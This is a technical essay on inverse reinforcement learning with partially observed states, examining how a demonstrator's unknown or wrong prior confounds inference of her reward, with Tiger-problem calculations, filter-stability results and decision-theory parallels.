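An analyst who can look up where the tiger was could catch the error, because the demonstrator finds the treasure 95% of the time when she opens a door at once, while someone with no information would find it only half the time. The demonstrator's actions and the sounds alone don't reveal the error.

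Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a learner has found the right reward. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly, and a model that includes the goal has to get the details nearly right to do better.

### Whether more observations wash out the prior

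More observations within an episode are a different kind of evidence because they change what the demonstrator believes. Suppose she can listen several times before opening a door, and the tiger stays where it is.

If the demonstrator starts at 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.5, the learner's estimate of her odds stays wrong by a factor of 19. In log odds, this is a constant gap of ln 19, or about 2.94. Each sound moves both beliefs by ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, so the gap is the same as if the demonstrator had heard about 1.7 more sounds from the left than the learner knows about.

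The corresponding probabilities can still converge, because they flatten out near 0 and 1.

| Balance of sounds so far | Her real belief in "left" | Belief the learner assigns her | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more from the left | 0.9997 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Two more from the left | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.029 |
| One more from the left | 0.991 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Even | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| One more from the right | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
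| Two more from the right | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Three more from the right | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

If the tip was correct, the difference shrinks quickly. If it was wrong and the tiger is on the right, the first sound increases the average difference from 0.45 to about 0.55, and the difference shrinks only with later sounds.

A demonstrator who loses reward each time she listens rarely listens long enough for her prior to stop mattering, so the choices that reveal most about her reward come while it still matters. She stops once another sound would help too little to justify the lost reward, and a confident prior brings her to that point sooner. In the standard Tiger benchmark, a demonstrator who starts out 95% sure that the tiger is on the left needs at most one sound from the left before she opens the right-hand door. A learner that assumes a prior of 0.5 puts her belief at 0.85 after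 that sound, when the best plan is to keep listening. Because she opens the door instead, the learner infers that her penalty for meeting the tiger is small.

A prior of exactly zero is worse still, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and so can never raise it above zero. Suppose the demonstrator is certain that the tiger is on the left when it is on the right, and she hears sounds whether or not she takes the listening action. After three sounds from the right she is still certain, and she opens the right-hand door. A learner that assumed her prior was 0.5 now estimates that she was 99.5% sure the tiger was behind that door. Each correct sound here has moved the learner's estimate further from her actual belief.

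### When the hidden state changes

If the tiger sometimes moves, the prior and other old information lose their value over time. Suppose the tiger swaps doors with probability q before each sound. Someone who was certain it was on the left must then assign probability q to the right, so even a prior of zero doesn't stay at zero. Without any sounds, each possible swap multiplies the difference between two people's probabilities by 1 − 2q. At q = 0.25, the difference halves at every step.

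Mathematicians call this problem filter stability. A filter is the rule that turns observations into beliefs, and it is stable if two copies that start from different priors eventually produce the same beliefs. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) distinguishes two ways this can happen: the influence of the hidden state's starting value can fade over time, or the observations can be informative enough to correct a wrong prior. A static tiger stays where it started, so only the sounds can correct the prior.

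Chigansky and Liptser, in *Stability of nonlinear filters in nonmixing case*, note that a filter can be unstable, so that the effect of a wrong prior may not fade, even when the hidden state is an ergodic Markov chain, roughly one whose long-run behaviour does not depend on where it began. Caution is needed because an observation can increase the distance between two beliefs. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give a three-state example in which one Bayesian update raises the average distance from 0.3 to about 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 2.

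McDonald and Yüksel prove that forgetting wins if the state changes enough to outweigh this effect. They measure both with Dobrushin coefficients. The transition coefficient δ(T) takes the two states whose possible futures are least alike and measures how much those futures overlap. It is 0 if they do not overlap at all and 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one. The observation coefficient δ(Q) does the same for the observations that two states produce. The average distance between the beliefs then shrinks exponentially if

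(1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q)) < 1

For a tiger that swaps doors with probability q (up to one half), δ(T) is 2q. For a sound that is 85% reliable, δ(Q) is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. The condition becomes (1 − 2q) × 1.7 < 1, which holds when q is above about 0.21. At q = 0.25, the distance falls by at least 15% per step on average. For a static tiger, q = 0 and the left-hand side is 1.7, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

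The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and McDonald and Yüksel point out that clearer observations make it harder to meet. If the sound were perfectly reliable, everyone would agree on the tiger's position after hearing it once, but the left-hand side for a static tiger would rise to 2. Their proof relies on the state's movement to remove the error and doesn't account for how informative observations also reduce it.

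The same caution applies when actions affect the state. McDonald and Yüksel's guarantee for that case has a condition that must hold even for the action that mixes the states least. In the standard Tiger benchmark, opening a door immediately removes the prior's effect on the belief but listening does not, so the benchmark does not meet the condition.

The result assumes that the wrong prior gives some probability to every state that could really occur, which rules out the true-state default unless the starting state never varies. It also compares a wrongly started belief with the belief of someone who knows the true starting distribution, which in IRL corresponds to a learner with a wrong prior watching a calibrated demonstrator. If the demonstrator's prior is wrong too, the result still helps under the same conditions, because both beliefs approach the correct one and therefore each other.

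### The 2026 bounds for learning from preferences

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) extends this work from beliefs to rewards. In preference-based reward learning, a person compares two records of behaviour and says which is better, and the learner looks for a reward that explains the choices. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the more one record's total expected reward exceeds the other's, the more likely the person is to prefer it. This expected reward depends on beliefs about the hidden state. The learner has to reconstruct those beliefs with an estimated model of the environment, so errors in the model cause errors in the beliefs and then in the reward.

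Their first main result bounds the average error in the reconstructed belief after t steps:

average belief error ≤ c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

Here c grows in proportion to the errors in the transition and observation models, and α = (1 − κP) × (4 − 3κΦ). The terms κP and κΦ are Dobrushin coefficients like those above, taken over all the models the learner might be using. The bound requires α to be below 1. Each step adds new model error, but the effect of old error fades, so the total error levels off.

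This result does not cover errors in b0. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the starting distribution is known and start both the true belief and the reconstructed belief from it, so the bound is zero at t = 0. In their simulations of this result, with 20 hidden states and 25 time steps, the belief error starts at zero, rises and then stays roughly level, whereas a wrong prior would make it start above zero.

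The result also excludes a static hidden state, for which κP is 0 and α is at least 1. Zolnouri and Cayci's condition is stricter than McDonald and Yüksel's because it must control an error that recurs at every step. To meet it with an 85% reliable sound, the tiger would have to swap doors with probability above about 0.34, compared with 0.21 for forgetting a wrong prior. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be conservative when the state mixes weakly or changes almost deterministically.

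Their second main result, which is more useful for thinking about priors, splits the bound on the reward error into three parts: a statistical part, a part caused by wrong beliefs, and a part caused by a stabilising term in the estimate. More comparisons shrink the first part but do not directly reduce the other two. They tested this by adding belief errors of a chosen size to simulated data with between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. More comparisons reduced the reward error, but larger belief errors generally left it higher at any given sample size.

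This part of the argument does not depend on where the belief error comes from. Zolnouri and Cayci note that another method of estimating beliefs could replace their filter if its average accuracy can be guaranteed. In principle, the same step could therefore turn a bound on the error from a wrong b0 into a bound on the reward error, though they do not derive one. Such a bound would cover only a wrong prior held by the learner, not one held by the people giving preferences, because Zolnouri and Cayci assume that those preferences follow the beliefs a correct model would give.

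### What simulations have tested

No published simulation appears to change only b0 and measure the error in the recovered reward, although one may exist outside the machine learning literature. The closest work changes other parts of the learner's model of the demonstrator.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of random decision problems and a driving task in which the learner either knew how a simulated person departed from rationality or always assumed softmax choice. In both settings, using the wrong model harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One example resembles a wrong prior. A person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider one further away. The learner assumes that she considered both and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Her error comes from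 limited planning rather than her initial belief, so we can't assume that a wrong b0 would have an effect of the same size.

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) addresses belief more directly, using simulated agents that search for food while holding wrong assumptions about the task. Its learner recovers both those assumptions and the reward. The experiment shows that a learner can recover the reward despite some mistaken beliefs if it estimates them, but it does not measure how fixing the wrong b0 affects the recovered reward.

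Skalse and Abate (2024) take a theoretical approach in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deriving how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model of behaviour before the learner draws faulty conclusions about the reward. They also provide tools for deriving these limits for new models. One could try applying these tools to a demonstrator who acts on beliefs, with b0 as the part the learner gets wrong.

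## Can behaviour reveal the prior and the reward separately?

When the hidden state is static, estimating the demonstrator's prior and reward together from her behaviour cannot correct a wrong prior without further assumptions, however much data there is. Almost any wrong prior, paired with a suitable reward function, predicts exactly what a rational demonstrator does.

### The rescaling argument

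Think of a policy π as a rule that gives an action for every possible record of past actions and observations. Let V(π,s) be its expected return in an episode where the hidden state is s throughout. The demonstrator doesn't know s, so the policy is worth the average to her:

V(π) = Σₛ b0(s) V(π,s)

Now replace b0 with another prior, b0′, that gives positive probability to the same states, and multiply every reward in state s by b0(s)/b0′(s). Because the state never changes, every reward she collects in an episode with state s gets the same factor, and so does V(π,s). The new prior then cancels:

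Σₛ b0′(s) × [b0(s)/b0′(s)] × V(π,s) = Σₛ b0(s) V(π,s)

Every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policy is still the best.

Suppose the demonstrator starts 90% sure that the tiger is on the left, and the learner assumes 50%. The factors are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for rewards when the tiger is on the left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when it is on the right. The treasure becomes worth 18 or 2, the tiger −180 or −20, and listening −1.8 or −0.2. Each cell below gives a plan's return with the tiger on the left, then on the right.

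| Plan | True rewards | Rescaled rewards | Value to her under either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right-hand door at once | 10, −100 | 18, −20 | −1 |
| Open the left-hand door at once | −100, 10 | −180, 2 | −89 |
| Listen, then open the right-hand door anyway | 9, −101 | 16.2, −20.2 | −2 |
| Listen, then open the door the sound did not come from | −7.5, −7.5 | −13.5, −1.5 | −7.5 |

More sounds do not help distinguish the two pairs. After observations h, the rescaled pair multiplies the value of every remaining option by P(h)/P′(h), where P(h) and P′(h) are the probabilities of h under the two priors. This number is positive and the same for all the options, so their order doesn't change. For example, after a sound from the right, the right-hand door is better than the left-hand one by 25 under the true pair and by 11 under the rescaled pair, so both demonstrators open the right-hand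 door.

At best, a rational demonstrator's behaviour reveals the products b0(s)R(s,a). Because the prior probabilities are positive, the learner can tell that she prefers treasure to tigers, but not whether she gives one state more weight because she thinks it likely or because more is at stake there.

This matters when someone else uses the learned reward. Suppose a helper wants to act on the demonstrator's behalf and knows that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. With her true rewards, the helper would listen first. With the rescaled rewards, it values opening the right-hand door at −1 and does so at once, although the expected value under her true rewards is −45. The helper repeats the demonstrator's mistake because the learner built her false belief into the reward.

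### The same problem in decision theory

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. In 1954 Leonard Savage published axioms under which a person's choices between acts reveal both her probabilities and her utilities. An act is an option whose outcome depends on an unknown state of the world. A policy in the door problem is an act, since its expected return depends on whether the tiger is on the left or the right.

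Savage's probabilities are unique only if a given outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that the axioms do not guarantee this. If a person's choices fit one prior with a state-independent utility, they also fit any other prior that gives every state a positive probability, with each state's utility multiplied by the ratio of the old probability to the new one. The new prior and rescaled utility satisfy all of Savage's axioms, including the two that people usually take to exclude state-dependence. A uniform prior can therefore always represent the choices, as Baccelli notes. So a learner that defaults to a uniform prior and lets the reward vary freely between states will never find that this prior fits badly.

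*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If it is worth twice as much to her in that case, her indifference implies an 82% chance of recovery, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%.

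When Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter, Savage replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" (quoted by Tsakas). That was reasonable for predicting choices among the same acts, because every rescaled pair of belief and utility gives the same predictions, but it is less reasonable for anyone who wants to use the belief or the utility on its own, as an IRL learner does.

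### Rewards that do not depend on the state

The rescaling makes rewards differ between states, so a learner could rule it out if it knew that some reward was the same in every state. The penalty for listening looks like a good candidate, since listening takes the same effort wherever the tiger is.

In the door problem, however, this knowledge does not help. The demonstrator incurs the penalty before she hears anything, so only its average over the two states affects her. The learner can rescale the rewards for opening doors, leave the penalty at −1 in both states, and still give every plan the value in the table.

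A state-independent reward does help if she can choose it after hearing a sound. Suppose someone offers her a choice between opening the right-hand door and taking a fixed payment, and varies the payment until she is indifferent. Before any sound, she is indifferent at −1, so she would pay up to 1 to avoid the door. After a sound from the left she is indifferent at about 7.9, and after a sound from the right at −32.5. Her first price has to be the average of the other two, weighted by how likely she thinks each sound is. If x is her probability of a sound from the left, then

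−1 = 7.9x − 32.5(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.78. With a sound that is 85% reliable, x is also 0.15 + 0.7p, where p is her prior for the left, so p = 0.9. Under the rescaled pair the three prices would be −1, 12.3 and −14.3, and the same calculation would give 0.5. In the standard Tiger benchmark, where she may listen again after the first sound, the penalty for the second listen can play the part of the payment.

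The calculation works only if the payment is worth the same to her in both states. This condition fails for the woman in Tsakas's example, and it can fail even for people who care only about money. Tsakas points out that an investor or a professional gambler may have side bets the analyst doesn't know about, which change what an extra payment is worth in each state.

**Symmetric prizes.** The learner may instead assume that the treasure has the same value behind either door, and that the tiger does too. Let D be the difference in value between the treasure and the tiger. Behaviour can reveal at most the ratio of p × D when the tiger is on the left to (1 − p) × D when it is on the right, which here is 99 to 11. Under the learner's assumption, D is the same in both states and cancels out, so the prior odds are 9 to 1 and the prior is 0.9.

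All the examples in the previous section assumed symmetric prizes, and the learner still went wrong because it had fixed the prior in advance. Estimating the prior removes that error only if the learner has enough evidence, and a single decision to open a door immediately is not enough. Symmetry also doesn't help much if the demonstrator's prior changes from episode to episode for reasons the learner can't see, as it did with the daily tips.

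The assumption that the prizes are symmetric can also be false. The rescaled rewards make sense for someone who has no idea where the tiger is but prefers the right-hand door because she knows the left-hand one leads to a smaller treasure or a fiercer tiger. A learner that assumes symmetric prizes will infer that she is 90% sure the tiger is on the left. This is the opposite of the error in the previous section, because it attributes the effect of her preferences to her beliefs.

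Even when the learner knows the whole reward and only the prior is unknown, a rational demonstrator's choice narrows it only to a range. At the stated rewards, if she opens the right-hand door at once, her prior for the left is at least 0.84. If she listens and then follows the sound, it is between 0.16 and 0.84.

It is harder to say where the known reward would come from, since IRL is meant for cases in which nobody has it. Watching her when she can see the tiger would not be enough. If the doors were glass, she would open the treasure's door every time, whether the treasure was worth 10 or 2. She would never have to weigh a loss in one state against a gain in the other, so her choices would not reveal the relative weight of the states, which is what the learner lacks.

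### A hidden state that changes

The rescaling multiplies every reward in an episode by the same factor, which is possible only because the state doesn't change. Suppose the tiger swaps doors with probability 0.25 at each step. A prior of 0.9 then drifts towards 0.5 while a prior of 0.5 stays the same, so the factors needed to hide the difference between them change over time.

| Steps since the start | Belief from a prior of 0.9 | Belief from a prior of 0.5 | Factor, tiger on left | Factor, tiger on right |
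|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If the reward function is the same at every step, no single pair of factors can rescale the prior and the reward without changing her behaviour. Her later choices depend mostly on the reward, so the learner can use them to infer the reward and then work out the prior from her earlier choices. This requires records from the beginning of the episode, when the prior still affects what she does. It also requires every part of the state to change. If the tiger moves between the doors but is permanently either tame or fierce, the prior and the reward can still be rescaled between "tame" and "fierce" without changing her behaviour, however often the tiger moves.

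The standard Tiger benchmark is an extreme case, because the demonstrator's belief returns to 0.5 whenever she opens a door. The learner can therefore use the later rounds to study her reward and the first round to study her initial prior.

Jacques Drèze proposed a related solution in 1961 for cases where the person can influence the state. Suppose the demonstrator can bang on the left-hand door, which drives away a tiger behind it half the time. If her prior that the tiger is on the left is 0.9, the chance that it is there is 0.45 under plans that include banging and 0.9 under plans that don't. If her prior were 0.5, the chances would be 0.25 and 0.5. To disguise a prior of 0.9 as 0.5, the learner would need to multiply the rewards by 1.8 when the tiger is on the left and 0.73 when it isn't for plans with banging, but by 1.8 and 0.2 for plans without it.

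Baccelli gives a precise condition for this to work. The person's options must produce at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that none of these sets is a weighted combination of the others. Two sets are enough for the door problem. Baccelli assumes that exerting influence has no effect on the person's utility, or the same effect whatever she does, and that an outcome's utility may depend on the state but not on the act that produced it.

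Baccelli argues that choices can identify a person's beliefs even when she has no influence over the state, though many theorists concluded otherwise. The proof requires only that different acts come with different probabilities, which also happens when someone holds several priors and judges each act by whichever prior makes it look worst. Such a person may reveal her whole set of priors without influencing anything. Nearly all IRL methods, however, assume a demonstrator who has a single prior and maximises expected reward. On Baccelli's account, her choices cannot identify her prior unless she can affect the state.

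### The same demonstrator with different information

A learner can also watch the demonstrator in a situation where her prior is known. Suppose someone flips a fair coin in front of her to decide where the tiger goes. If her rewards are the stated ones, she will listen first, because opening a door at once now has an expected reward of −45. If her rewards are the rescaled ones, she will open the right-hand door immediately. One episode with the coin therefore separates two explanations that fit her behaviour in the original setting equally well, as long as she is rational, trusts the coin and her rewards have not changed.

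Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use the same idea. They add a person's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require her actual preferences to be consistent with them. They can then derive probabilities and utilities together even when utility depends on the state. However, *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the hypothetical distribution is arbitrary, so the derived probability isn't guaranteed to be unique. The 2000 paper further develops a system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee uniqueness. In the coin example, the extra probability isn't arbitrary if the demonstrator really believes it, but the learner has to know that she does.

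The change must be to her prior. A more reliable sound is not enough if she is rational, because the rescaling works for any reliability. This seems to conflict with *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019), which shows that two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other, can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. One treatment is enough if the analyst knows how the signals work.

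The difference is that Lu uses data on how often each choice occurs across many independent signals. As Tsakas explains, the method takes the person's own probability for each signal from these observed frequencies. In the door problem, it would assume that she expects to hear the tiger on the left as often as she really does. If the tiger is on the left half the time, half the sounds come from the left, and the calculation returns a prior of 0.5 even if she started out at 0.9. The method would recover the actual starting distribution, which is her prior only if she is calibrated. Assuming calibration may be reasonable for experienced loan officers, who are among Lu's suggested applications, but a learner meant to allow for false beliefs should avoid it.

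Tsakas proposes to work through a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is related to the first but that the person doesn't care about in itself. In the example, the husband joins a drug trial and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug. She says that if he recovers, there is an 80% chance that he had the drug, and if he doesn't, 40%. Only one probability of recovery is consistent with these answers:

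0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5

So she gives him a 25% chance of recovering in the trial. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Half the patients get the placebo, so her probability that he would recover without the drug is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%. The method now assumes that once she knows whether he has recovered, she won't care which treatment he had. This is far easier to believe than the earlier assumption that she has no stake in his recovery.

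The method requires someone to elicit those conditional probabilities through bets or incentivised questions, which a learner with only a record of behaviour usually can't do. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* goes further and argues that any complete solution to state-dependent utility needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

### What softmax noise adds

So far we have assumed a rational demonstrator, whose choices reveal only which option is best. A softmax demonstrator's choices also reveal how much better it is, because she makes fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger. The rescaled pair changes these differences after a sound, so in principle we can use her mistakes to distinguish the prior from the reward.

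The calculation resembles the one with payments. Under softmax choice, the log odds that she opens the right-hand door rather than the left equal the difference in their values divided by λ. Her log odds before any sound must equal the average of her log odds after each sound, weighted by how likely she thinks each sound is. With λ = 10, the true rewards and a prior of 0.9, her log odds are 8.8 before a sound, 10.6 after one from the left and 2.5 after one from the right. The weight on a sound from the left is therefore 0.78, which implies a prior of 0.9, as before. λ cancels out, and the prizes don't have to be symmetric.

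The table compares the real demonstrator with two imaginary ones who have a prior of 0.5. One has the rescaled rewards. The other has rewards chosen to match the real demonstrator's common choices, with a gap between the treasure and tiger rewards of 178 when the tiger is on the left and 2 when it is on the right.

| Log odds of opening the right-hand door | Prior 0.9, true rewards | Prior 0.5, rescaled rewards | Prior 0.5, gaps of 178 and 2 |
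|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sound | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| After a sound from the left | 10.6 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| After a sound from the right | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The rescaled rewards are fairly easy to rule out, because they predict that she opens the right-hand door 75% of the time after a sound from the right, and she does so 92% of the time. The rewards in the last column are much harder to rule out. They match how often she listens, which door she opens without listening and what she does after a sound from the right. They differ only in how often she opens the left-hand door just after hearing the tiger there, which is about once in 39,000 times for the real demonstrator and once in 3.6 million for the imaginary one. A learner would need an enormous number of episodes to detect that difference. Her behaviour would reveal more if the stakes were lower and she made mistakes more often.

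The learner would also have to rely on the softmax model for extremely rare events. Suppose that, besides making softmax errors, she picks a door at random once in every 500 openings. Nobody would notice this in ordinary data. Yet her log odds would fall to about 6.77 before a sound and 6.88 after a sound from the left, and a learner using the calculation above would estimate her prior at 118%.

Other equally plausible noise models remove the information. If the demonstrator chooses a whole plan by softmax at the start of the episode and then sticks to it, her choice depends only on the plans' values, which the rescaling leaves unchanged. The information is also lost if her carefulness varies with what she has heard. A demonstrator with a prior of 0.5 and the rescaled rewards behaves exactly like the real one if her λ is 15.6 after a sound from the left and 4.4 after a sound from the right.

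Econometricians' version of the model, which replaces mistakes with private shocks to the reward, shows where the extra information comes from. It assumes that the shocks have the same size whatever the hidden state is and whatever the person has observed. Like the fixed payment, the shocks therefore give the learner a state-independent reward against which to measure everything else. If the assumption is false, those measurements will be wrong.

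### The conditions of Chang and colleagues

*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) gives formal conditions for identification in a model of this kind. The person and the analyst see the same observations, neither sees the hidden state, and only the person sees the reward shocks. The analyst wants to recover the reward and the hidden dynamics, meaning the probabilities that govern how states change and produce observations.

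Chang and colleagues prove that the data identify the dynamics, and the rewards of all actions but one, if the analyst knows

- the initial belief, which they call x0
- the number of hidden states
- the discount factor
- the distribution of the shocks
- the reward of one reference action in every state.

They describe the first two as mild additions to what analysts already need when the state is visible, but for this question the first is the whole difficulty. The reference action does not remove that difficulty. If the analyst sets that action's reward to zero in every state, rescaling it by 1.8 and 0.2 leaves it at zero.

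In their model, as in Choi and Kim's, the analyst also uses the initial belief x0 both to reconstruct the person's beliefs and to predict how often each observation will actually occur. The model likewise assumes that the person knows the true dynamics. So even when the analyst estimates x0, the model already assumes that the person's prior is calibrated.

Chang and colleagues do consider an unknown x0. Each value of x0 can give a different estimate, and they prove that the set of possible estimates shrinks to the truth as the record gets longer. Their proof, like the results on filter stability, requires a contraction coefficient below 1, so that differences between beliefs fade. The coefficient is exactly 1 for a static hidden state, because someone certain that the tiger is on the left and someone certain that it is on the right stay equally far apart after any sound that is possible in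 both cases. The theorem therefore does not cover the door problem.

The estimator first finds the dynamics that best predict the observations. It then holds these dynamics fixed, rebuilds the beliefs with Bayes' rule, and adjusts the reward step by step to make the recorded choices more likely. The procedure converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best fit overall.

Chang and colleagues apply it to deciding when to replace bus engines. An engine is in a good or bad hidden state, monthly mileage is a noisy signal of that state, and the operator can maintain or replace the engine. They first simulated 3,000 buses for 100 periods. The estimated dynamics were within 0.006 of the true values and the estimated rewards within 0.012. The results were almost the same when x0 was treated as unknown. The estimated replacement cost was then 9.230 instead of 9.231, and the true value was 9.243.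 With only eight periods of data, treating x0 as unknown changed the estimated dynamics by at most about 0.1.

This is good evidence that the initial belief, x0, matters little for a problem like bus engines. The state changes, the operator sees new mileage every month, and a replacement always produces a good engine, so the operator's belief is known again after each replacement. The simulated operators also knew the true dynamics. Of the features that make x0 harmless here, the door problem shares only a correct understanding of the sound.

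On real data from buses with 1975 GMC engines, the model's log-likelihood was −3,819, compared with −4,495 for an earlier model that treated mileage as the whole state. The estimated monthly maintenance cost of an engine with 300,000 miles was about $28 in good condition and $120 in bad condition. The figure for good engines is very uncertain, with a standard error as large as the estimate. The better fit supports the idea that operators respond to something hidden. When the state is static, however, every rescaled pair fits equally well, so fit alone could not show that a model had separated beliefs from costs.

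### When the demonstrator's way of planning is also unknown

The rescaling argument assumes that the demonstrator uses Bayes' rule and maximises her expected reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all her biases and false beliefs, so a prior such as b0 would be one part of the planner. The learner is given her complete policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward.

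Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any policy. For a demonstrator who opens the right-hand door at once, the learner could propose:

- a planner that opens the right-hand door whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward for doing exactly what she did
- a planner that always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty for doing exactly what she did.

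The usual response to this kind of problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Once a program can generate the policy, each of these three explanations takes only a few extra lines, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible explanation also gives another of about the same length, in which the demonstrator wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always acts against it. They conclude that observation alone isn't enough, and that the learner also needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake.

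Armstrong and Mindermann's result is broader and more damaging than the rescaling argument. A reversed planner can make a tiger better than treasure, while rescaling can only exaggerate or shrink what is at stake in a state. The ambiguity from rescaling also disappears under the right conditions, such as the episode with the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching the demonstrator in more environments may not resolve their problem, because an unrestricted planner can explain whatever she does there.

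Critics have replied that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they too could propose degenerate pairs, such as an empty starting point with a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Few people think this stops simplicity from being a useful guide in physics. The critics also say that the argument is missing a step. The degenerate explanations are short because they build on the shortest program that generates the policy. If that program uses the person's real planner and real reward, then the true explanation is the shortest. The evidence against this is mostly that human psychology is complicated, but a complicated explanation can still be the simplest one available.

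Defenders answer that physicists can often predict events without settling which part of the explanation is the law, but a learner meant to help someone has to know which part is that person's reward. A few extra rules would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but slightly more complicated pairs would replace them, and rules that excluded those too would amount to specifying the right answer by hand. The reversed pair is the hardest case for the critics because its length is so close to that of the original pair.

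Preferring simple rewards helps more when the planner is fixed and only the prior is uncertain. In the door problem, the true rewards take three numbers to specify: one for treasure, one for the tiger and one for listening. The rescaled rewards take six, so a learner that prefers simple rewards will choose the prior of 0.9. This preference is another form of the symmetric-prizes assumption, and it fails in the same case, when the demonstrator really does have more to fear from the left-hand door.

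## How can the prior be estimated together with the reward?

A learner that can safely assume something like symmetric prizes can treat b0 as another unknown and look for the combinations of prior and reward that best explain what the demonstrator did. This joint inference is easy to write down but often slow to compute. Most published methods instead leave b0 out or assume that it matches the real starting distribution.

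### The joint likelihood

The joint likelihood is the probability of the recorded actions, given the recorded observations and a candidate pair of b0 and R. The learner computes it in three steps:

1. Start the belief at the candidate b0 and update it with Bayes' rule after each recorded action and observation. This gives a belief bₜ for every choice she made.
2. Solve the decision problem for the candidate reward, which gives the value Q(b,a) of each action at each belief.
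3. Use softmax choice to turn those values into probabilities, and multiply together the probabilities of the actions she took.

P(actions | observations, b0, R) = Πₜ [ exp(Q(bₜ,aₜ)/λ) ÷ Σₐ exp(Q(bₜ,a)/λ) ]

The reward affects this likelihood through Q, and the prior affects it through the beliefs at which the learner evaluates Q. If the demonstrator starts several episodes from the same b0, the learner multiplies their likelihoods.

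A maximum-likelihood learner picks the pair with the highest value. A Bayesian learner also weighs each pair by how plausible it was beforehand:

P(b0,R | record) ∝ P(actions | observations, b0, R) × P(b0) × P(R)

P(b0) is the hyperprior. Adding up the results over all values of b0 gives the probability of each reward, accounting for uncertainty about the demonstrator's prior.

### A worked example

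Suppose the learner thinks that the tiger's reward is either −100 or +8, and the demonstrator's prior for "tiger on the left" is either 0.5 or 0.95. It gives the four combinations equal weight and sets λ to 1, so it expects the demonstrator to make fewer mistakes than in the earlier examples. The demonstrator then opens the right-hand door without listening.

| Prior for "left" | Tiger's reward | Value of opening right | Value of opening left | Value of listening | Probability that she opens right |
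|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −100 | 4.5 | −94.5 | 3.5 | 0.731 |
| 0.95 | +8 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 0.652 |
| 0.5 | −100 | −45 | −45 | −7.5 | 0.00000000000000005 |
| 0.5 | +8 | 9 | 9 | 8.7 | 0.365 |

With a prior of 0.95, she would open the right-hand door whatever she heard, so listening first is worth exactly 1 less than opening it now. The probability in the top row is therefore 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁹⁹) = 0.731. In the bottom row, it is 1/(2 + e^(−0.3)) = 0.365.

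Since the four combinations started with equal weight, the probability that the tiger's reward is −100 is the sum of the two "−100" rows divided by the sum of all four:

0.731 / (0.731 + 0.652 + 0.365) = 0.42

A learner that fixes the demonstrator's prior as uniform can consider only the bottom two rows of the table. It assigns a reward of −100 a probability of about one in seven quadrillion, because it has ruled out a non-uniform prior, which is the only plausible reason someone who fears the tiger would act like this.

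Joint inference gives −100 a probability of 42%, which is below the learner's initial 50%, although −100 is the true value. Her action was weak evidence about the tiger. Even if the learner knew that her prior was 0.95, it would give −100 a probability of only 53%. But the learner is 79% sure of that prior, and otherwise the reward must be +8, so the weighted average is 0.79 × 0.53 + 0.21 × 0 = 0.42.

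Maximum likelihood gives a more decisive answer than is justified. It selects the top row, which has the highest probability, but a reward of −1,000 for the tiger would fit equally well with a prior of 0.95.

The answer also depends on the hyperprior. With a uniform hyperprior, the probability of −100 falls to about 24%, because only a demonstrator who started out at least 84% sure would have had good reason to open the door at once.

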